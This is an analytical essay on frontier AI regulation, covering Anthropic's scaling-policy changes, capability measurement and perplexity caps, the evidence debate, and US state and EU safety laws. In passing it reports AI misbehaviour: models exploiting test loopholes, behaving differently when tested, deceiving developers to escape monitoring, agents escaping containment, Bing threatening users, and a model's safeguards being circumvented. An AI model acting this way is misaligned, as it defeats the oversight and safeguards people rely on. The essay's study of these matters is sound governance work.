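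Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. According to GovAI, a model meets the new one if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. This is roughly the higher of the two research thresholds in the old policy. Under the old rules, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy only recommends something similar for the whole industry.

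Anthropic says it changed the threshold because its old policy created a bad incentive. Declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so staff had a reason to conclude that a model was still below it. The company may also have changed the threshold because its models were getting close to it. A threshold that requires subjective judgment is especially weak when the people making the judgment also bear the consequences of a positive result.

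Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Instead, the company promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and published a list of nonbinding safety goals. GovAI was critical at first but came to see the change as better than keeping a promise the company probably wouldn't honor. The earlier policy already had an escape clause in case competitors didn't adopt similar protections, and Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 measures. GovAI's remaining complaint was that the company still largely reports on itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on in making important decisions.

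The revisions have continued:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the research threshold refers to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, rather than the productivity of researchers.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.
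- Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

The April clarification shows that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the threshold is defined. Suppose an AI model doubles what each researcher produces, but experiments must still wait for scarce computer chips, so overall progress rises by only 30%. The model would cross the threshold if it refers to researcher output, but fall well short if it refers to overall progress.

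### How fast a baseline goes out of date

AI tests become obsolete much faster than the baseline analysis for a power grid, which can remain useful for years because transformers change slowly. When MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, according to Understanding AI. Scores then levelled off at around 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. When every strong model gets nearly the same score, evaluators can no longer use the test to tell which is more capable.

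Newer tests have stayed difficult for AI models for months rather than years. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, while frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Even the lower score would have made any policy based on the March result badly out of date.

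Forecasters have mostly underestimated this pace. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, did about as badly as the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

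Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the wet-lab trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the trial. Respondents forecast that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. Fewer than 7% of either group did.

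Forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve at tests but overestimated how much that improvement would help a beginner in a laboratory. Regulators need to predict both. One trial isn't enough to establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to adjust every forecast upward.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a measurement that doesn't depend on exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers begin by training a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. They then test the model on text it has not seen:

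loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ), and perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

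Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calling loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as coding. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. These scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

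| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule prohibiting models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan says loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warned that a cap would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

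In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap would miss by studying models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models. If the best private models follow the same pattern, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into the later stages.

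Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. The results have improved quickly since then. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph of these results may partly reflect how the company measured them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

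In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that Pachocki had already acknowledged several problems with limiting perplexity. Companies measure it on different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, or which dangerous abilities will appear at a given value. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could manipulate the number, so auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, because even an incomplete one would slow development and could be improved later.

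Judging models by the computing power used to train them, an older approach, also has problems. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, because training methods had become more efficient.

The two companies disagree less than the argument suggests, since Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan would use a capability index for finished models, tests of whether safety monitors still work on those models, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. This would cover much more of what matters than perplexity does, but perplexity is a single number with an exact formula, while evaluators are still working out how to measure two of his three items.

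## What are the arguments for and against waiting in frontier AI?

Most people on both sides agree that the evidence about catastrophic risks from AI is thin, but they disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. The case for waiting is strongest for rules that restrict what developers may build or release, and weakest for duties to test models and disclose the results.

The dispute developed around SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Around that time, academics, executives and politicians began calling for "evidence-based" AI policy, and the news site Transformer observed that many of them also criticized the bill.

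### Nobody has measured the added risk

Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argues that governments should create new rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Existing laws already cover much of what people do with computers, and a rule aimed at a danger that search engines also pose would waste effort. As an example of a false alarm, Casado points to OpenAI's GPT-2, which many people thought was too dangerous to release, though far more powerful models were then in use for years with little effect on security.

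It is hard to say when this condition would be met. Casado doesn't specify how much understanding is enough or who should produce it. The wet-lab trial with novices was a direct attempt to measure marginal risk, but its main result was inconclusive and newer models came out before it ended. A government that waited for a conclusive result on each generation of models might never act. GPT-2's harmlessness is also weak evidence about models with abilities it lacked. In August 2026, Sexton (2026) wrote in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that catastrophic harm was still theoretical but that the capabilities, especially in hacking, were not.

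Casado's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still applies the marginal-risk test. The firm's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* also says the law should punish people who use AI to do harm and leave the development of models alone. This is a reasonable approach to fraud, because courts can punish the fraudster and compensate the victims. It is much weaker against someone who wants to kill thousands of people and doesn't expect to survive. According to Fortune (2024), Casado said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should be a voice in the debate without driving it.

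### Rules that are hard to undo need strong evidence

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers made a more limited argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good. By this reasoning, the town below the glacial lake could buy a siphon on weak evidence but would need strong evidence to move everyone uphill.

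The seventeen still wanted more transparency from developers, early warning systems as soon as possible, and perhaps a registry of capable models. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will enable large cyberattacks could agree in advance on what to do if it does.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the proposal's four milestones are "unworkably vague". The first is a taxonomy of risks, which an existing database arguably already provided, so it is unclear whether that milestone has been met. If nobody can tell when the evidence is good enough, opponents of a rule can always ask for more. Casper and colleagues add that five of the article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. One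 was Meta's vice president of AI research. These ties are relevant to readers, but they don't make the argument wrong.

The blueprint could address the complaint about vagueness, since it would commit people to a response before they knew whom the evidence favored. But its conditions would have to be measurable. Anthropic wrote a blueprint of this kind for itself, then couldn't tell whether its models had met the conditions.

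### Crude thresholds catch the wrong models

Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered models according to their cost and the computing power used to train them. A small specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also hold a large model to strict standards even when the model performed basic tasks.

Later developments support part of this objection. The bill's initial threshold was $100 million in computing costs and 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer calculations. The bill would have let a state agency change the threshold from 2027, but until then it might not have covered some of the world's most capable models.

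Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost for some purposes. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A wrong threshold for banning models may keep a harmless product off the market, whereas a wrong threshold for registering them makes a company fill in unnecessary forms. They think computing power and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

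That reply deals with harmless models that a threshold includes, but Newsom also worried about dangerous models that it misses. His veto, however, left both those models and the large ones unregulated. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said the companies now "face no binding restrictions", according to Legal Dive. Newsom's objection is therefore a better argument for a different threshold than for no law, and he seems to have agreed. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe", and exactly a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

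### Forecasts of catastrophe are too unreliable

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues against basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters usually estimate a risk from similar past events or a reliable theory. For extinction by AI they have neither, so they rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

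A good track record doesn't show whom to trust about rare events, because most forecasts concern fairly common ones. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with an otherwise identical one who never gives a probability below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better.

Supporters of waiting also argue on political grounds that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a number nobody can justify does not provide one. This matters most for burdensome measures such as limits on releasing open models, which anyone can download.

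Aryeh Englander replied in a reader comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this objection by recommending policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

Suppose a rule would prevent one in a hundred extinctions, and extinction counts as a loss of only $10 trillion. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the rule is worth about $5 million a year on the superforecasters' median risk estimate, $38 million on the experts' median, and $150 million on an estimate of 12%. A rule that costs $3 million a year is worth its cost on all three estimates, while one that costs $100 million is worth it only on the highest. The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and people who put the risk near zero would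 reject even the cheap rule. But the objection has more force against expensive rules than cheap ones.

It also applies less to smaller disasters. A regulator concerned about an attack on a hospital network doesn't need to estimate the chance of extinction, and has past attacks to learn from.

### Early rules protect big companies and bad tests

Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $5 million annual audit would be 0.05% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $25 million. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, warned in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that regulation could entrench the biggest technology companies in this way.

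The usual solution is to exempt small developers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on a regulatory plan that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) doubts that this is enough. A start-up would still face the full cost of audits and evaluations when it became a frontier developer, which Khan compares to a tollbooth. How much this would deter start-ups depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays, which OpenAI's plan left open.

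A test written into law may also outlive its usefulness. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, for example, stayed difficult for AI models for only a few months. According to a review in Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor take the broader view that anything governments do now to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to be misdirected.

Legislators can require developers to evaluate certain risks without naming a test, and let an agency update the methods. But Khan warns that an agency that keeps rewriting its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical expertise, which at present means the developers. Public consultation makes it harder for companies to capture the agency, but also slows the agency down. Waiting would not remove the developers' influence, because the same companies would still have the expertise later. The government could reduce that influence by hiring its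 own experts.

### Nobody can enforce a term that nobody can measure

OpenAI's plan would require developers to evaluate their models for several dangers, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure either of these two. The plan also doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. A company can't know whether it is complying with duties this unclear, and a court can't easily punish it for violating them.

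Khan's best example is a 2022 US law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident. Europe may face a similar difficulty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes this duty as depending on one definition.

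Someone who wants rules now could reply that a definition needs a deadline and a responsible agency, and that a statute can provide both. The 2022 law shows that a statute doesn't guarantee a prompt result, but a definition might not have come any sooner without the law.

Khan thinks Congress could quickly adopt disclosure duties and whistleblower protections, because models for both already exist. Her main worry is that Congress might cancel state AI laws, as OpenAI's plan proposes, before the federal replacement can work. Her argument therefore supports delaying only the duties that depend on unfinished measurements and the cancellation of existing state laws.

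### Developers control much of the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring proof of harm before regulating rewards companies for not looking for it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because the records may help an opponent in court. If regulators act only on evidence of harm, companies have another reason to avoid producing it.

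Casper and colleagues compare waiting for mature hazard science with the conduct of the tobacco industry, which questioned the science on smoking while people continued to die. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco companies is unfair to many people who ask for evidence, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating them as a single group. Tobacco companies hid studies that confirmed the harm, whereas AI developers publish many results that count against their own products, and some of the missing evidence doesn't exist. Bommasani and colleagues also use the tobacco example in the California report, but say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

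*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed support to the worry about industry influence. It analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses were therefore not overwhelming officials with research in their public comments. Tran and colleagues think businesses' fewer citations fit poorly with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. But the study covered businesses of every kind, and it couldn't detect whether companies had withheld evidence.

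The incentive problem also limits which disclosure rules would help. If a law only requires companies to publish the results of tests they choose to run, a company can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests. The law would have to require the tests as well.

### Harm may come before proof

People often use the evidence dilemma to argue for acting early, because acting too late may be harder to correct than acting too soon. A government can repeal an unnecessary rule, but if capabilities jump suddenly while it waits for strong evidence, mitigation may no longer be possible. For example, nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

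A record without disasters can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. If each launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time.

But this argument could justify precautions against almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't spend much preparing for an alien invasion, although proof of one would also come too late. Supporters of early action therefore need some positive evidence that the danger is real. They also need evidence that their remedy would work, because acting early risks adopting useless measures.

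Bommasani and colleagues reply in the California report that evidence can include predictions as well as observed harm. They write that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. That prediction relies on well-tested physics, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of how models will behave or what people will do with them. The experimental results collected in the report are a better example, such as models outscoring virologists or exploiting loopholes in their tests. These results don't prove that a catastrophe is coming, but they are evidence of a kind that the alien case lacks.

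### The chance to act may pass

The California report also warns that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Its main example is the internet. Researchers were recommending better computer security by 1976, when few people used networks. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that was meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had disrupted 5% to 10% of them. The government prosecuted him, but the weaknesses in the network's design remained and became much harder to fix once businesses depended on it.

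Casado draws the opposite lesson from internet worms. He argues that policymakers can recognize a new kind of risk when it appears and then respond. Both accounts are partly right, because governments and companies did respond to worms but had to work around a design they could no longer easily change.

Acting early can also prevent stronger rules later. The first US rule on cigarette labels, in 1966, required only a mild warning, and weak federal rules then blocked stronger measures by the states. Khan has a similar concern about Congress overriding state AI laws. She adds that when a complete plan is presented as urgent, legislators are tempted to adopt it as written, including the parts hardest to reverse.

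SB 1047 is weak evidence that opportunities to legislate pass quickly, since California passed another AI safety law within a year of the veto. The argument for acting before a deadline seems more convincing when the deadline comes from the technology. For example, security built into a model's development is easier to require before the model is released than after people have copied it.

### Duties can produce the missing science

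Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, risk assessments by outsiders and incident reports. FERC had used similar reasoning when it refused to wait for planners to gain experience with storm models, since no rule required planners to use them.

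Companies might object that these duties are a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to meet some of the most demanding ones. That answer applies less well to a new competitor that has made no such promise. A second objection is that disclosure leads to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues agree that it might, but only if the information persuades policymakers, and they don't think a democracy should protect itself from information.

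A more serious problem is that companies required to produce evidence may produce bad evidence. Companies that use different methods will publish results that nobody can compare, and Khan notes that few outside auditors are qualified to check them. She suggests that the government assess the models itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Even poor reports might show which methods need work, but legislators shouldn't assume that requiring reports will be enough to develop the science.

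Opponents of strict rules find this argument against waiting the easiest to accept. The seventeen researchers who wanted committal policy to rest on strong evidence also wanted transparency and incident reporting.

### Who had moved by 2026

Five of the seventeen later helped write the California report, finished in June 2025, which takes no position on any particular bill. They still called for evidence, but they put more weight on predictions and on acting while there is still an opportunity. One reason they gave was that evidence of several dangers had grown since the veto, including the danger of AI helping novices with biological weapons.

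OpenAI wrote in its 2026 plan that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments", partly because it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement. It wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the center has the expertise and staff. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could stop or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

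The Trump administration also acted, without a new statute. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes an executive order of June 2, 2026, that set up voluntary oversight. Within weeks, the government had used it to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. On June 12, the government also used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. Sexton complains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and that officials lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

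Sexton uses this episode to argue for mandatory vetting by a set procedure. In 2026 there was no such law, and the government intervened without published criteria, though opponents of regulation often assume that companies can release what they like when no law stops them. The episode is a strong argument for clear procedures, although a president determined to favor or punish a company might also misuse a vetting law.

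Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose restricting who can have powerful models, but their recent writing is more urgent. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say policymakers must "invest heavily in improving resilience" or be forced into harsher and less effective measures. By resilience they mean defenses spread across society rather than a single barrier around the technology. Andreessen Horowitz seems to have changed its position the least.

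### How far the comparisons hold

Supporters of early rules often compare AI with older hazards. Sexton, for example, says the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The car example is wrong in one important respect, because American carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards and the government doesn't approve each model before sale. The other comparisons are more useful, though each has flaws.

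| | Solar storms | Reactors | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the regulated technology change? | Over decades | Over decades | Little after approval | Within months |
| What can experts estimate from? | Decades of magnetic records | Tests of parts, a few accidents | Trials of each drug | Tests of ability, smaller incidents |
| Does the hazard adapt to protection? | No | Floods and earthquakes don't | Rarely, as when bacteria become resistant | Yes |
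| Could a strict rule move the activity abroad? | No | Not for existing plants | Partly | Partly |

AI evaluations go out of date much faster than studies of power transformers. This weakens the case for waiting, because the results soon lose value, but it equally weakens the case for detailed early rules, which go out of date just as fast. The reactor orders after Fukushima are a better precedent for AI than the geomagnetic storm benchmark, because they called for portable pumps, which didn't depend on an exact estimate of the hazard.

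Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, because they can observe thousands of small impacts and extrapolate to large ones. The risk from solar storms can be estimated in a similar way, although NERC and its critics still disagreed widely about the estimate. AI has no record of catastrophes, and no known relationship between small incidents and large ones. A regulator therefore can't expect to get a reliable design basis just by waiting for more years of data.

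Unlike solar storms, AI hazards can adapt to safeguards. Attackers look for gaps in a model's safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. A safeguard that passes today may fail next month even if the model hasn't changed. Nuclear security is a closer comparison than nuclear safety, because the NRC requires plants to defend against a specified force of attackers. This comparison suggests that AI safeguards need repeated testing by people trying to defeat them.

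**Drug approval.** The wet-lab trial borrowed its method from medicine. But a drug has a stated use and a defined group of patients, while a general-purpose model has countless uses, and users can extend its abilities with new tools after release. Drug regulators can put the burden of proof on the company because they have an accepted form of proof. Without an accepted form of proof for AI, regulators would either block releases or approve them on weak grounds. Sexton also concedes that approval can be slow. The Food and Drug Administration approved a sunscreen ingredient in June 2026 that Europeans and Asians had used for years.

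A country might gain an advantage over others by regulating AI less, whereas it gains none by leaving its own power-grid transformers unprotected. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) rejects the comparison between open models and nuclear danger and points to China's rapid progress. If people can download a similar model from abroad, a domestic ban prevents less harm and costs domestic companies more. This is a good argument against strict rules in a single country, but a much weaker one against disclosure requirements, which cost less. A country can also apply its rules to foreign companies that sell there, as it does with drugs, though that doesn't stop anyone from downloading a free model.

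### Disagreements about facts and about who pays for mistakes

Research could, in principle, settle some of this dispute. People disagree about how much models help attackers, how quickly that is changing, whether safeguards work, and what compliance would cost a start-up. Someone who holds a view on these questions should be able to say what result would change it. Casado rightly focuses on marginal risk but doesn't say how much would justify a new law. Many supporters of early rules don't say what evidence would persuade them to drop a rule.

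Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, so more research on AI wouldn't settle them. Suppose two legislators agree that a safeguard would cost developers $1 billion and has a 5% chance of preventing $15 billion of harm to the public. One votes against it because the expected benefit, $750 million, is less than the cost. The other votes for it because the developers chose to take the risk and the possible victims did not.

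Making developers pay for the harm they cause would narrow that gap, because a company would have a reason to buy the safeguard whenever its own estimate of the danger was high enough. OpenAI's plan would keep companies liable for severe harms, but Khan notes that it includes little detail on how. Liability also works poorly for the worst cases, since no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and those killed could not be compensated.

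Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the government must justify any limit on people's freedom with reasons those people could accept. Casper and colleagues worry more about companies imposing risks on a public that can't see the evidence. Both principles are reasonable, and they conflict most when a rule is expensive and the evidence is poor. A rule that only requires a developer to test its model and report what it finds restricts little freedom and gives the public some of the evidence it lacks.

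## Which AI requirements can bind before evaluation matures?

Governments can already require AI developers to report accidents, protect whistleblowers, guard their models against theft and publish safety plans. Officials can check compliance with these rules without measuring how dangerous a model is. Approving models or capping their abilities would mean relying on tests that are still weak. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have so far avoided giving anyone the job of doing either. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing any test the models had failed.

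The table runs from the requirements that need the least evaluation science to those that need the most.

| Requirement | Evaluation science needed | What officials can check today | How it fails if tests are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Almost none | Late reports, retaliation against staff | Companies overlook incidents |
| Secure the model's weights | Little | Whether hired hackers can get in | Companies guard the wrong models |
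| Publish and follow a safety framework | Little to publish, more to apply | Whether the company keeps its promises | Nobody can tell when a threshold applies |
| Test models and report results | Some | Whether the company ran the tests and reported them honestly | Readers trust misleading results |
| Undergo outside audits | Some | Records, staffing and procedures | A dangerous model gets a clean audit |
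| Submit a safety case | A lot | Gaps in the argument | A good argument rests on bad evidence |
| Obtain approval before release | A lot | Whether the model passed the chosen tests | Officials block safe models and approve dangerous ones |
| Stay below a capability limit | The most | Computing power and test scores | The limit restricts the wrong thing |

### What four laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers," the developers of these models that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, choose mitigations and protect their models. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments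 when they release a new frontier model. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the act requires the same frameworks and release reports as California does, but that the framework must also be detailed. A new state office will enforce the act and can write further rules.

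Illinois went further on July 6, when its governor signed SB 315, which requires annual outside audits. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, early versions of the New York bill also required outside testing, and California's legislators added a similar duty in July 2025 and then dropped it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers operate in all of them.

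The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these requirements, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

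| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2, 2025; fines a year later |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Outside assessment | Say how far outsiders took part | Say how far outsiders took part | Annual audit | External evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
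| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

### Incidents, whistleblowers and stolen models

Officials can require incident reports before they agree on how to measure a model's abilities, but they first have to define an incident. All three states chose the same narrow definition, in which three of the four categories require that harm has already happened. If a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the company doesn't have to report a critical safety incident until the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The EU Code calls for a report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

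The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A company with poor tests could honestly conclude that the risk hasn't materially increased. After AI agents escaped containment in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting backed by the power to investigate.

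Whistleblower protection relies even less on tests. SB 53, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), protects employees who work on these risks if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. It may be hard to form a reasonable belief about a danger that nobody can measure, but an employee can report a missing document without any belief about danger. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

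SB 53 requires companies to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, but sets no minimum level of security. An inspector could still test that security by hiring people to try to break in. Strong security is expensive, so a company that underestimates a model's danger may protect it too lightly. Security also can't contain a model once the company has published its weights.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

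The legislature can make safety frameworks binding now because it leaves the hardest question, how much danger is too much, to each company. Suppose company A promises extra safeguards if a model doubles a novice's chance of completing the steps toward a biological weapon, while company B promises them only for a tenfold increase. Both then build models that triple the chance. Only company A has to add safeguards, and once it does, both companies comply with SB 53.

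California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. This gives the framework some force, but it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A company can also change its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic replaced one of its research thresholds in February 2026, California had no power under the law to make it keep the old one.

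The duty to report test results also depends on the company's own framework. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments that the framework calls for, so a company that plans few tests has little to report. The AI Act requires the evaluations themselves, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

### What an auditor can certify

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Under the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to people with expertise in frontier safety, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must report on whether the developer has substantially complied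 and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

This would expose a developer that skipped a promised test. But the audit covers compliance, and the bill doesn't require anyone to check whether the thresholds are strict enough or the tests are good, so company B would pass. An audit of the model's safety would need better tests than evaluators have.

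The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay gives developers time to prepare. It also gives auditors time to hire, which matters because few are qualified. The delay is harder to justify for frameworks, since large developers already have to publish them in California.

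### Safety cases

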